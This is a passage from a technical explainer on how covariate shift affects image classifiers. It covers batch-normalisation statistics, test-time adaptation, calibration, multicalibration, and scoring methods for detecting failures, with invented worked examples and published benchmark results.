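| Ensemble of ten | Calibration error | 0.020 | 0.026 |

If the single network was overconfident in every bin, its calibration error equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, its mean confidence fell from about 70.5% to 64.8%. Calibration improved because this drop was larger than the 3.7-point loss of accuracy. The Brier score, which reflects both calibration and accuracy, got about 6% worse. The confidence scores also changed, so a failure detector needs a new threshold.

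The accuracy loss is to be expected. The new photographs resemble the old ones, so the stored statistics still suit them and re-estimation only adds noise. When Schneider and colleagues tested the same images, accuracy approached its original level as the batches grew, so larger batches might have avoided much of the loss.

Re-estimation also helps little when images are difficult because of what they show. On ObjectNet, the gain was small and group normalisation did better. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs chosen because a standard network misclassifies them, re-estimation raised another network's accuracy only from 1.80% to 1.87%, although its calibration error fell from 0.41 to 0.29. A team that checked only calibration could mistake this for a substantial improvement.

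Fully replacing the training statistics with statistics from the new data can be harmful when the style of the images or the collection they come from changes. In *Test-Time Batch Statistics Calibration for Covariate Shift*, You, Li and Zhao (2021) trained networks on several image collections and tested them on another. Their benchmarks included VLCS, which combines four photograph collections; PACS, which includes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches; and Office-Home, which shows everyday objects in several styles.

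| Benchmark | Stored statistics | Re-estimated statistics | Blend with 90% weight on stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.2% | 57.9% | 77.8% |
| PACS | 85.3% | 83.7% | 87.9% |
| Office-Home | 66.5% | 63.9% | 68.4% |

You et al. suggest that the new statistics no longer match the weights the network learned with the old ones. As evidence, they plotted the network's features for target images, and each class formed a looser cluster after re-estimation. However, when they trained a new final classifier on labelled target images, it made fewer errors with the re-estimated network's features than with the original's. They take this as a sign that re-estimation reduces the shift, even though it makes the classes less distinct.

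Their blend gives the stored statistics the same weight however many images there are, and it averages standard deviations instead of variances. With 64 images, a 90% weight on the stored statistics corresponds to N = 576, far above the 8 to 128 that Schneider and colleagues suggest. Those smaller values are meant to reduce noise from small samples, but on Office-Home, replacing the stored statistics entirely did worse even with batches of 200. A 70% weight worked better for outlining objects in street scenes, so developers should choose the weight using some of their labelled target examples and check it on others.

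Networks trained on very large collections of images may gain little from re-estimation. Schneider and colleagues tested versions of ResNeXt-101, a large convolutional network, on ImageNet-C. Re-estimation lowered the mean corruption error of the version trained only on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7. For the same design first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the error fell only from 51.7 to 51.6, and for a larger version it rose from 45.7 to 47.3. Nado and colleagues also found that re-estimation worsened accuracy and calibration for a network trained with 300 million additional images. They suggest that such large collections already contain many images like the corrupted ones, so the stored statistics suit corrupted images better than estimates from a small batch.

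### Methods that adjust more than the mean and variance

Two channels can have the same mean and variance but differently shaped distributions. *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* (Mehrbod, Vianna et al., 2025) therefore matches each channel's whole distribution to its training distribution. The method saves each channel's percentiles on 10,000 training images, then computes the same percentiles on a target batch. For example, an activation halfway between the 30th and 31st percentiles of the target batch moves to halfway between the saved 30th and 31st percentiles.

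The minimum and maximum need separate handling, because a small batch rarely contains values as extreme as those among 10,000 images. Mehrbod and colleagues estimate the saved minimum and maximum by averaging over many samples of 100. Cutting off values beyond the 1st and 99th percentiles instead lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C to about 3%.

Matching percentiles improves only modestly on ordinary re-estimation. On moderately corrupted ImageNet images, in batches of 128, a ResNet-50 reached 41.6% accuracy with stored statistics, 52.7% with re-estimated ones and 53.9% with matched percentiles. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images with the same batch size, matching percentiles did slightly worse than re-estimation, at 62.4% against 63.5%. The main advantage of matching percentiles is that it also works in networks with group or layer normalisation. It raised the accuracy of a vision transformer on the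 same ImageNet images from 60.0% to 63.7%. But the percentiles come from the target batch, so an unusual mix of classes can distort them too.

Tent re-estimates the statistics and also adjusts each layer's scale and offset to reduce the entropy of the network's predictions:

entropy = −Σ p_c log p_c

Here p_c is the probability the network gives to class c. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. Lowering entropy can help considerably when every image in a stream has the same corruption. In You and colleagues' comparison, the average error on ImageNet-C was 49.9% with re-estimation alone and 44.0% with Tent. But on DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles, adding Tent to their blended statistics lowered accuracy from 41.0% to 35.4%.

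A network can have zero entropy and still be wrong if it assigns every image to the same class with complete certainty. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Adapt in the Wild* that Tent could drive a network to this state under severe noise, even with group normalisation. With batch normalisation, Tent also performed worse on mixed corruptions and in batches smaller than eight. Group and layer normalisation were generally steadier because their statistics do not depend on the batch.

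Niu and colleagues' method, SAR, skips images with high-entropy predictions because their updates tend to be unreliable. It also favours weights where small changes have little effect on entropy, and restores the original weights if average entropy becomes suspiciously low. A later version also discourages internal features that favour particular classes. These safeguards reduce the risk of collapse, but the network still learns from its own predictions. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* identifies the two main risks of adapting over a long period as accumulating errors and forgetting the original training. Saved statistics carry less risk because they do not change after each prediction.

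### Evaluation rules and choices

A network that uses the test batch has more information than one that classifies each image alone. The *WILDS* leaderboard therefore bars methods that adapt to test data, according to Tong and colleagues. In the main protocol used by Li Combeau and colleagues, a network can adapt to an earlier set of unlabelled images but can't use statistics from the evaluation batch, so its prediction for an image doesn't depend on the other images in the batch. This protocol is also the fairer test for a hospital that will save its statistics once and classify later scans individually.

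| Situation | Choice to test first |
|---|---|
| At least 32 images with the same kind of shift and a class mix like that in training | Re-estimate the statistics and save them |
| Fewer than 32 such images | Blend, with N between 8 and 128 |
| Several scanners or sites | Save separate statistics for each |
| One class much more common than in training | Keep the stored statistics |
| New images that closely resemble the source images | Keep the stored statistics |
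| A change of artistic style or image collection | Blend, with about 90% of the weight on the stored statistics |
| A network trained on a very large image collection | Keep the stored statistics unless labelled examples show a gain |
| Group or layer normalisation | Leave the network unchanged, then compare percentile matching |
| Rules that forbid use of the evaluation batch | Use stored statistics, or ones from separate target images if the rules allow |

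## Why confidence that was accurate on validation data misleads after a shift

Covariate shift can make a network's confidence scores miscalibrated even if the network is unchanged. Calibration compares a confidence score with the average accuracy over all the inputs that receive that score, and a shift changes which inputs those are. Re-estimating batch-normalisation statistics also changes the scores themselves.

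### Calibration as an average

Write s(x) for the confidence score at input x and, as before, a(x) for the probability that the prediction there is right. The accuracy at confidence level c is:

accuracy at c = Σ p(x) a(x) / Σ p(x), summing over the inputs with s(x) = c

A model is calibrated if its accuracy at every confidence level c equals c. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call this top-label calibration because it concerns only the class that the model predicts. Under covariate shift, the model's confidence s(x) and its probability of being correct a(x) stay the same at every input x, but the input distribution p(x) changes. If inputs at the same confidence level differ in a(x), a change in their proportions can change the accuracy at that level.

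The invented classifier is right on 96% of easy scans and 60% of hard ones. Suppose that, of 100 validation scans, it gives confidence 0.90 to 50 easy ones and all 10 hard ones, and 0.96 to the other 40 easy ones. At 0.90, 48 + 6 = 54 of the 60 predictions are right, which is 90%. At 0.96, every scan is easy, so 96% of predictions are right. Both confidence levels are therefore calibrated.

Half the scans at the second hospital are hard. If the easy ones split between the two confidence levels as before, then in every hundred scans, about 28 easy ones and all 50 hard ones get confidence 0.90. Hard scans now make up 64% of the scans at that level instead of 17%.

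| | Validation data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scans with confidence 0.90 | 60% | 77.8% |
| Accuracy at 0.90 | 90.0% | 72.9% |
| Share of scans with confidence 0.96 | 40% | 22.2% |
| Accuracy at 0.96 | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Mean confidence | 92.4% | 91.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.4% | 78.0% |

Accuracy falls by 14.4 points but mean confidence by only 1.1, so a team that monitored confidence alone would barely notice the shift. With a threshold of 0.90, the failure detector accepts every prediction, and the error rate rises from 7.6% to 22%. A threshold of 0.96 keeps the error rate among accepted predictions at 4%, but the share of predictions it accepts falls from 40% to 22%.

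The higher level stays calibrated because all its scans have the same chance of a correct prediction, so their proportions do not matter. A model that output the true p(y|x) for every input would have this property at every level. Its maximum softmax probability would equal a(x), and it would stay calibrated under any covariate shift. In the example, it would assign a confidence of 0.96 to every easy scan and 0.60 to every hard scan. Its mean confidence and accuracy on the test data would both be 78.0%. It would still make 22 errors per hundred scans, but a threshold of 0.90 would now withhold all the hard scans and accept the easy ones with a 4% error rate.

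Covariate shift can also make a calibrated model underconfident. If the second hospital had only easy scans, predictions with confidence 0.90 would be right 96% of the time.

### Calibration within many subgroups

No developer can learn the true p(y|x) exactly from limited data. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced a weaker aim, **multicalibration**, as a measure of fairness. It requires a model to be calibrated overall and within every subgroup in a chosen collection, and the subgroups can overlap.

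Their motivating example is a lender that gives every member of a poor community the community's average probability of repaying a loan. These predictions are calibrated for the community as a whole but too low for its creditworthy members. Calibration within every possible subgroup would require near-perfect predictions, so the definition covers only subgroups that a chosen class of rules, such as small decision trees, can pick out. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that developers can adjust any existing predictor to meet this definition without increasing its squared error relative to the true probabilities.

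In the invented example, the model fails this test on the validation data alone. Among scans with confidence 0.90, the model is right on 96% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. Correcting each subgroup would replace 0.90 with 0.96 for easy scans and 0.60 for hard ones, and the new scores would stay calibrated for any mix of the two. But this correction requires a way to identify hard scans from the image.

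The link to covariate shift comes from Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*. They replace subgroups with weighting functions g(x), which can count some inputs more than others. Applied to confidence, with r equal to 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, their condition is:

|E_source[g(x)(r − s(x))]| ≤ α, for every g in the collection

Now suppose that the collection contains the importance weight w(x). Under covariate shift, weighting the source data by w gives the target average:

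E_source[w(x)(r − s(x))] = E_target[r − s(x)] = target accuracy − target mean confidence

This difference is therefore at most α in size, even though the developers used no target data. If the collection contains only an approximation to w, the bound increases by the approximation error. The condition controls only the overall average, so calibration at each confidence level needs the stronger, original form of multicalibration.

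Kim and colleagues tested the idea by predicting 15-year death rates. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on one US health survey and applied it to another with a different mix of people. The true death rate was 27.7% in the first survey and 17.6% in the second. The ordinary forest's estimate for the second survey was off by 1.1 percentage points, and the multicalibrated version's was off by 0.5. The multicalibrated version was also closer in 11 of 12 demographic groups, all except people aged 75 and over.

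The choice of collection affects how well multicalibration handles a shift. In a second experiment, on voting, Kim and colleagues created artificial shifts of different shapes. A version multicalibrated with decision trees did well when a decision tree generated the shift, but had considerable errors when a smooth logistic function generated it. Developers have to choose the collection before they know what shift they will face.

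To handle concept shift, multicalibration needs subgroups that depend on labels as well as inputs, according to *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024). Like importance weighting, multicalibration cannot help with inputs that are missing from the source data.

Developers can look for missed subgroups by training a second model on held-out source data to predict when the classifier is right. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, draw on a proof that strong multicalibration is equivalent to a model being able to predict its own errors well. If the second model predicts correctness better than the confidence score does, some recognisable group of inputs has scores that are too high or too low. In the invented example, the second model might learn to distinguish the hard scans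 from the easy ones that also have confidence 0.90.

This kind of correction can also improve failure detection, because it changes the order of the scores. *Calibrated Variant Effect Prediction at the Residue Level Using Conditional Score Distributions* examines models that predict whether a genetic variant causes disease. These models can look calibrated overall but be systematically wrong for some subgroups of variants. Adjusting for the subgroups improved calibration and made several models better at separating harmful variants from harmless ones.

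### Wrong levels, wrong order and unfamiliar inputs

A shift can damage confidence scores in three ways, which call for different remedies.

After a shift, the confidence levels can be wrong while the order of the scores remains useful. In the example above, the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, is 0.60 on the validation data and 0.62 on the test data. The ranking was already weak before the shift, and it did not get worse. With some labelled target scans, the developers could estimate how often predictions with each score are now correct and choose a new threshold.

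The order itself can also break down. Suppose instead that 30 of the 50 hard scans in every hundred at the second hospital show an implant that was absent from the first hospital's data, and that the model gives them confidence 0.99. Accuracy is still 78%, but the chance that a right prediction outscores a wrong one is now 0.39, which is worse than a coin toss. Raising the threshold then makes the accepted predictions less accurate:

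| Threshold | Coverage | Error rate among accepted predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100% | 22% |
| 0.96 | 52% | 25% |
| 0.99 | 30% | 40% |

Detecting confident errors after the shift requires a different score, because rescaling the confidence scores without changing their order leaves the same wrong predictions at the top.

The implant scans also illustrate high confidence far from the training data. A softmax score depends on how much higher the model scores one known class than the others, which may be unrelated to whether the training data included similar inputs. For example, suppose a two-class model with one input feature x gives the first class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). If the training data lie between −1 and 1, the model's confidence in that range is at most 0.88. At x = 5, well outside the range, its confidence is 0.99995.

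Under new-class shift, every prediction on an input from a new class is wrong, however the developers rescale the confidence scores. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested networks trained only on handwritten digits with images of letters, and most of the methods they tried gave confident answers. They also trained networks to identify ten classes of bacteria from DNA, then added sequences from 60 other classes to the test data. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of predictions with confidence of at least 0.9 were right.

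### The 2019 benchmark

The same study was the first large comparison of confidence under shift. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on images with 16 types of corruption at five intensities. They also tested text classifiers and models that predict clicks on advertisements. They simulated a shift in the advertising data by replacing a growing share of the recorded categories with random ones. As with other tests on damaged inputs, these shifts are not strictly covariate shifts.

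One of the methods they compared was **temperature scaling**, the most widely used way to calibrate a finished network. It divides the raw class scores z, called logits, by a single number T before the softmax:

probability of class j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ exp(z_k / T)

A T above 1 lowers the confidence of every prediction and a T below 1 raises it, but the predicted class stays the same. Developers choose the T that makes the validation labels most probable. The invented classifier is already calibrated on its validation data, so the best T is 1 and the method leaves it overconfident by 13 points at the second hospital.

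Another method was a **deep ensemble**, which averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree where the training data determine the answer and may disagree elsewhere. If three networks assign probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10 to a class, the average is only 0.67. An ensemble can therefore lower its confidence on individual unfamiliar inputs, whereas temperature scaling applies the same T to every input. An ensemble does not help if all its networks make the same mistake.

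The table gives the median and upper quartile of the expected calibration error over all the shifted versions of each dataset.

| Data | Measure | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | Upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet | Upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
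| Advertisement clicks | Median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| Advertisement clicks | Upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

Every method's calibration got worse as the shift grew. On images, ensembles did best, and temperature scaling was still better than no correction, though by much less under the heavier corruptions. On advertisement clicks, temperature scaling made calibration worse, and the ensemble was no better calibrated than a single network, although its Brier score was better. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its calibration under heavier shifts, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from size alone. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

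### Later networks

The 2019 image tests used ResNets. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers and found that calibration deteriorated more slowly under corruption in two newer designs without convolutions, vision transformers and MLP-Mixer. Larger models were also better calibrated under shift. The amount of pre-training data did not explain the differences between designs. For one family of ResNets, calibration error after temperature scaling hardly changed when the pre-training data grew from 1.3 million to 300 million images.

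Some later networks start out underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested ConvNeXt and two heavily pre-trained networks, EVA and BEiT. On ordinary ImageNet images, ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had a calibration error of 0.094, mostly because its confidence was too low. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for these three networks but rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for older ones.

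This improvement comes partly from two errors cancelling out. Suppose a network has 86% accuracy and 77% mean confidence, and a shift lowers its accuracy by 10 points and its confidence by 3. Its underconfidence shrinks from 9 points to 2. If the developers had first calibrated it on validation data, so that its confidence started at 86%, the same shift would leave it 7 points overconfident. Hekler and colleagues observed this kind of reversal in EVA, where temperature scaling increased calibration error by 0.018 at the second-highest severity of image corruption and by 0.034 at the highest.

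Findings from ImageNet may not carry over to medical images. On four medical datasets, including X-rays and ultrasound, Hekler and colleagues found that both older and newer convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, including new mammography scanners, chest X-rays from another source and the Camelyon17 hospitals. Networks fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks pre-trained on general data) were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch. Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated than single networks, whatever other method the team used.

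For single networks, the most effective addition was a set of texture photographs. The team added about one for every ten images in the validation data used for calibration, and labelled each as equally likely to belong to any class. This improved calibration under shift even on medical tasks, where the textures look nothing like the data. With temperature scaling, it probably works because fitting to these labels raises T, which lowers confidence on every input.

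Raising the temperature to correct confidence on the test data makes the model underconfident on the source data. In the invented example, T = 2 lowers a confidence of 0.90 to 0.75 and one of 0.96 to 0.83. Mean confidence on the test data falls to 76.8%, close to the accuracy of 78.0%. But on the validation data it falls to 78.2%, well below the accuracy of 92.4%. The detector does not improve, because the scores keep their order.

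Roschewitz and colleagues often found this trade-off between source and target calibration, including when they trained networks with label smoothing and entropy regularisation, two penalties on high confidence. Texture photographs often made ensembles worse, perhaps because averaging had already lowered their confidence. Applying temperature scaling to each network before averaging worked best for ensembles under shift, but scaling the averaged probabilities generally gave better calibration on source data.

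The problem also affects language models. *CALIBER* (2026) trains these models to state their confidence before and after they reason about a question. Models trained on mathematics problems also became better calibrated on science and trivia questions, but their stated confidence on those questions still differed from their accuracy.

### The distance from an ideal detector

Another way to judge a failure detector is to compare it with an ideal one, which gives every right prediction a higher score than every wrong one. If the model's overall accuracy is A, the accuracy among the predictions that the ideal detector accepts at coverage k is:

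1 if k ≤ A, and A/k if k > A

Rabanser and Papernot define the **selective classification gap** as this ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy at the same coverage. They measured it on CIFAR-10 images with increasingly severe corruption and on Camelyon17 tumour patches from a new hospital. The gap widened as the shift grew. They conclude that abstaining no longer isolates the easy inputs.

However, the gap can widen even when the ranking has not got worse. In the first invented example, the ideal accuracy at 78% coverage is 100% on both datasets. If the detector chooses at random among tied scores, its accepted predictions are 93% right on the validation data and 79% right on the test data. The gap grows from 7 points to 21 because there are more errors to catch, even though a right prediction is slightly more likely to outscore a wrong one on the test data than on the validation data.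 To find out whether the ranking has got worse, developers need to measure it separately.

Rabanser and Papernot divide the gap into parts caused by ambiguous inputs, a weak classifier, a poor ranking, small samples, and a remainder that includes shift. Temperature scaling does little for the ranking, because it never changes the order of the scores with two classes and can do so only occasionally with three or more. For example, a prediction with logits 1, 0 and −10 has confidence 0.73, just below the 0.74 of a prediction with logits 1.74, 0 and 0. At T = 2, their confidences become 0.62 and 0.54, which reverses the order. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error but left the gap almost unchanged, while ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most.

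Training five networks takes about five times as much compute as training one. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) proposes a score that requires training only one network. It compares the predictions of versions of that network saved at different points in training. An input whose predicted class keeps changing between versions gets a lower score, even if the final version is confident.

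## Testing whether confidence still separates right from wrong predictions

After a shift, a failure detector is useful only if right predictions still tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. Recalibration hardly changes this order, so developers have to test the order on labelled examples from the target data. They can use the same test to check whether another score separates right from wrong predictions better than maximum softmax probability.

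### The test procedure

For the invented chest-scan classifier, the test has five steps:

1. Fix the classifier, including its batch-normalisation statistics.
2. Label a sample of scans from each shift the detector is likely to meet, such as each new scanner or hospital. Add a sample from the first hospital that played no part in training, and some scans of conditions the classifier cannot name.
3. Compute every candidate score for every prediction, with any settings chosen on separate data.
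4. Measure how well each score ranks the predictions, first within each sample and then on a mixture like the one expected in use.
5. Compare each candidate with maximum softmax probability on the same scans, resampling whole patients to get a confidence interval for the difference.

Step 1 matters because some methods change the classifier as well as the confidence score. Jaeger and colleagues point out that each of these methods is then evaluated on a different set of errors. A method that makes the classifier worse may add errors that are easy to detect, which makes its ranking look better even though more errors go undetected.

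The test is less precise when the sample contains fewer errors. For a ranking quality of about 0.8 on the scale defined below, a standard approximation gives a margin of about ±0.03 with 220 errors among 1,000 scans, and about ±0.09 with 22 errors among 100. Many differences between published scores are smaller than that. The paired comparison in step 5 is usually more precise, as with the two versions of the network earlier.

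### Measures of ranking

The **failure AUROC**, the ranking measure from the previous section, is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

The **area under the risk-coverage curve**, or AURC, is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. The **excess AURC** subtracts the AURC of an ideal detector, which accepts every right prediction before any wrong one. An example with five invented predictions shows how to compute all three:

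| Score | Prediction | Coverage if the threshold is here | Selective risk | Selective risk in the ideal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | Right | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | Wrong | 60% | 33.3% | 0% |
| 0.80 | Right | 80% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.60 | Wrong | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Average | | | 19.7% | 13.0% |

Three right and two wrong predictions make six pairs. The right prediction has the higher score in five of them. In the sixth, the right prediction scores 0.80 and the wrong one 0.90, so the failure AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AURC is 0.197, and the excess AURC is 0.197 − 0.130 = 0.067. Papers often multiply both values by 1,000, which gives 197 and 67.

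AURC gets worse when accuracy falls, even if the ranking does not. If only one of the five predictions were wrong and it had the lowest score, the AURC would be 0.04. With two wrong predictions in the two lowest places it is 0.13, although both rankings are perfect. The invented classifier shows the same effect with an imperfect ranking. These figures use the scores from the previous section and accept tied predictions in random order:

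| | Validation data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.4% | 78.0% |
| Failure AUROC | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| AURC | 0.054 | 0.143 |
| AURC of an ideal detector | 0.003 | 0.026 |
| Excess AURC | 0.051 | 0.116 |

The AURC nearly triples, while the failure AUROC improves slightly. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) uses the excess AURC to compare networks of different accuracy, but this measure only partly corrects for the difference in accuracy. Here it more than doubles because there are more errors to catch, which is also why the selective classification gap widened in the previous section.

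The developers therefore need both failure AUROC and AURC. Failure AUROC measures how well confidence still ranks correct predictions above wrong ones after the shift. AURC measures the errors that remain among accepted predictions, which depend on both the classifier and the detector, so it is the better guide when a method changes the classifier too. Both measures average over a range of thresholds that includes ones no hospital would choose, so the developers should also check selective risk near the coverage they need.

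### The FD-Shifts benchmark

FD-Shifts, the 2022 benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, was the first to compare scores from separate research fields on the same errors. It uses six image collections: Camelyon17, iWildCam (the wildlife photographs from *WILDS*), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, and BREEDS, which groups ImageNet photographs into broad classes. The shifts include new hospitals and camera sites, unfamiliar varieties of a known class, 15 types of image corruption at five severities, and new classes either similar or unrelated to the old ones.

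The simplest confidence scores are the maximum softmax probability, the entropy of the probabilities, and the largest logit, all taken directly from the classifier's outputs. Several others run the network 50 times with dropout, which switches off random parts of it, and combine the outputs. ConfidNet trains an extra network to predict the probability of the true class. Deep Gamblers trains the classifier with an option to abstain. For a vision transformer, Jaeger and colleagues also tested the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from those of the training classes, adjusted for how widely the features vary.

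The table gives the AURC of maximum softmax probability, multiplied by 1,000, for a convolutional network and a pre-trained vision transformer.

| Data and shift | Convolutional, source data | Convolutional, shifted data | Transformer, source data | Transformer, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 10.1 | 143 | 0.09 | 62.5 |
| BREEDS, new varieties | 8.19 | 175 | 1.89 | 105 |
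| Wildlife, new camera sites | 62.3 | 69.5 | 86.1 | 70.6 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 70.2 | 289 | 14.2 | 69.0 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 5.62 | 93.0 | 0.95 | 9.77 |

Despite this deterioration, no published alternative beat the softmax baselines across the realistic shifts. Maximum softmax probability, with or without averaging over dropout passes, was best or close to best on all the source data and all the shifts that kept the original classes. ConfidNet did slightly better at the new Camelyon17 hospital (132 against 143, where lower is better) but much worse on wildlife photographs from new sites (144 against 69.5).

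The result counts two baselines, so it is less reassuring for someone who has to choose a score in advance. Averaging over dropout passes usually helped the convolutional network, but it worsened the transformer's AURC at the new hospital from 62.5 to 304.

The rise from 10.1 to 143 on hospital slides shows that the best-known score let many more errors through at the new hospital, and the alternatives did little better. The rise alone does not show that the ranking got worse, because the invented classifier also ends at 143 with a slightly better ranking than before.

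### Why detectors of unfamiliar inputs did poorly

The largest logit and the Mahalanobis distance are often used to spot inputs from new classes. In FD-Shifts, they did best when the new classes were unrelated to the old ones, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. When the classes stayed the same, softmax scores usually did much better than either. On unfamiliar varieties in BREEDS, the transformer's AURC (lower is better) was 159 with the Mahalanobis distance and 105 with maximum softmax probability.

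This is because an unusual input is not necessarily misclassified, as the example of the apes and bears showed. In an invented test, 50 scans come from a familiar scanner, with 4 errors, and 50 from an unfamiliar one, with 10 errors. A perfect detector of unfamiliar scans gives one high score to the first group and one low score to the second. Its failure AUROC is only 0.62, because 40 of the 50 scans with the low score have correct predictions and the detector cannot separate them from the 10 errors. If the unfamiliar scans all showed a new disease instead, all 50 predictions would be wrong and the same detector would have a failure AUROC of 0.96.

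### Rounding can spoil softmax scores

Jaeger and colleagues noticed that saving logits with fewer digits made the ranking worse. At limited precision, a softmax probability close enough to 1 rounds to exactly 1, so predictions that should have different scores are tied.

With two classes and the usual 32-bit numbers, confidence rounds to exactly 1 when the logits differ by more than about 17. Predictions with differences of 18 and 25 therefore get the same confidence. With 64-bit numbers, their confidences remain distinct.

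Accurate networks suffer most, since they have the most predictions near 1. The table shows results for the vision transformer on source data.

| Data | Predictions affected at 32 bits | Failure AUROC at 32 bits | Failure AUROC at 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 0.859 | 0.949 |
| BREEDS | 52.6% | 0.889 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.3% | 0.901 | 0.903 |
| Camelyon17 | 14.5% | 0.964 | 0.964 |

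The remedy is to convert the logits to 64-bit numbers before applying the softmax, or to divide them by a temperature first. Converting the probabilities after the softmax doesn't recover the lost precision. The developers should make this correction before comparing scores, because a new score can otherwise appear to beat maximum softmax probability only because of rounding.

### Scores based on margins

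The **logit margin** is the difference between the two largest logits. It needs no softmax, so it avoids this kind of rounding. With two classes, it ranks predictions in the same order as maximum softmax probability. With three or more, the orders can differ because the maximum softmax probability also depends on the other logits.

Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, prefer the margin because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number cannot change its ranking. It can change the softmax ranking, as in the previous section, where a temperature of 2 reversed the order of two predictions. That temperature halves their margins of 1 and 1.74, which keeps them in the same order. Liang and colleagues also prove that the softmax ranking approaches the margin ranking as the logits grow.

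A second version, the geometric margin, divides each logit by the length of that class's weight vector before taking the difference, which gives distances to the classifier's decision boundaries. The two versions performed similarly in most tests.

The next table compares the logit margin with maximum softmax probability on mixtures of ordinary and shifted data. The ImageNet results are for EVA, a large pre-trained transformer, and the Amazon task is to predict ratings from product reviews. The last two columns average selective risk only over coverages up to 10%, where the detector accepts just its most confident predictions. All values are multiplied by 1,000.

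| Data | Margin, all coverages | Softmax, all coverages | Margin, up to 10% | Softmax, up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and corrupted copies | 47.7 | 59.3 | 2.4 | 45.2 |
| Wildlife, old and new camera sites | 100 | 101 | 18.4 | 13.8 |
| Amazon, old and new reviewers | 142 | 140 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

On ImageNet the difference at low coverage is very large, and margins also did best with the three other ImageNet networks in the study. On the two natural shifts there was little difference over all coverages, and softmax was somewhat better among the most confident wildlife predictions. The margin is still worth including in any test because it takes almost no computation and needs no training data. Scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs again did poorly. One of them, which combines all the logits into an "energy", had an AURC of 344 on the wildlife mixture.

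### Adding a distance to the predicted class

Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, is meant to supply information that maximum softmax probability leaves out. An image classifier represents each image as a list of features just before its final layer, and in the vision transformer ViT-B/16 there are 768 of them. At any given image, only one direction in this 768-dimensional space changes the softmax score to a first approximation, so small movements in the other 767 directions leave the score almost unchanged.

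That count is less striking than it seems, because any smooth single-number score has the same property, including CANARY's own. Shin and Kim accept that the argument only shows where extra information could be, and they used experiments to find which directions contain it.

Those experiments explain why earlier feature distances added little. They mostly measure how clearly an image belongs to one class rather than another, which the softmax score already reflects. When a distance was used alone, comparing an image with its predicted class instead of with all the training data improved failure AUROC by 5.6 points. The advantage shrank to about 0.2 points when the distance was combined with softmax confidence, although the comparison with the predicted class remained more reliable on difficult natural photographs.

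CANARY therefore removes the main directions before it measures distance:

1. It takes the features of correctly classified training images and finds the 512 directions in which they vary most. It discards these directions and keeps what is left, the residual.
2. For a new image, it finds the training residuals of the predicted class and measures the distance to the 100th nearest.
3. It converts the distance and the softmax score to percentiles among correct validation predictions. Call these s_r and s_m, where a high value means a typical distance or a high confidence.
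4. It combines them with a weight w:

score = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r

Shin and Kim tune only the weight, w, for each network. They choose it on ordinary validation images, without any shifted data, and it ranged from 0.70 to 0.95. Suppose w is 0.9 and two images both have a softmax percentile of 0.60, but one has a typical residual (s_r = 0.50) and the other an unusual one (s_r = 0.01). Their scores are −0.53 and −0.92, so the second image ranks as low as an image with a typical residual and a softmax percentile of 0.39.

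Shin and Kim tested five networks on 77 sets of shifted images each: 75 combinations of corruption and severity from ImageNet-C, plus ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. CANARY matched or improved on the excess AURC of maximum softmax probability in 382 of these 385 tests. Its worst loss of failure AUROC was 0.0002. The gains were consistent, but small:

| Network | Failure AUROC, softmax | Failure AUROC, CANARY | Excess AURC × 1,000, softmax | Excess AURC × 1,000, CANARY |
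|---|---|---|---|---|
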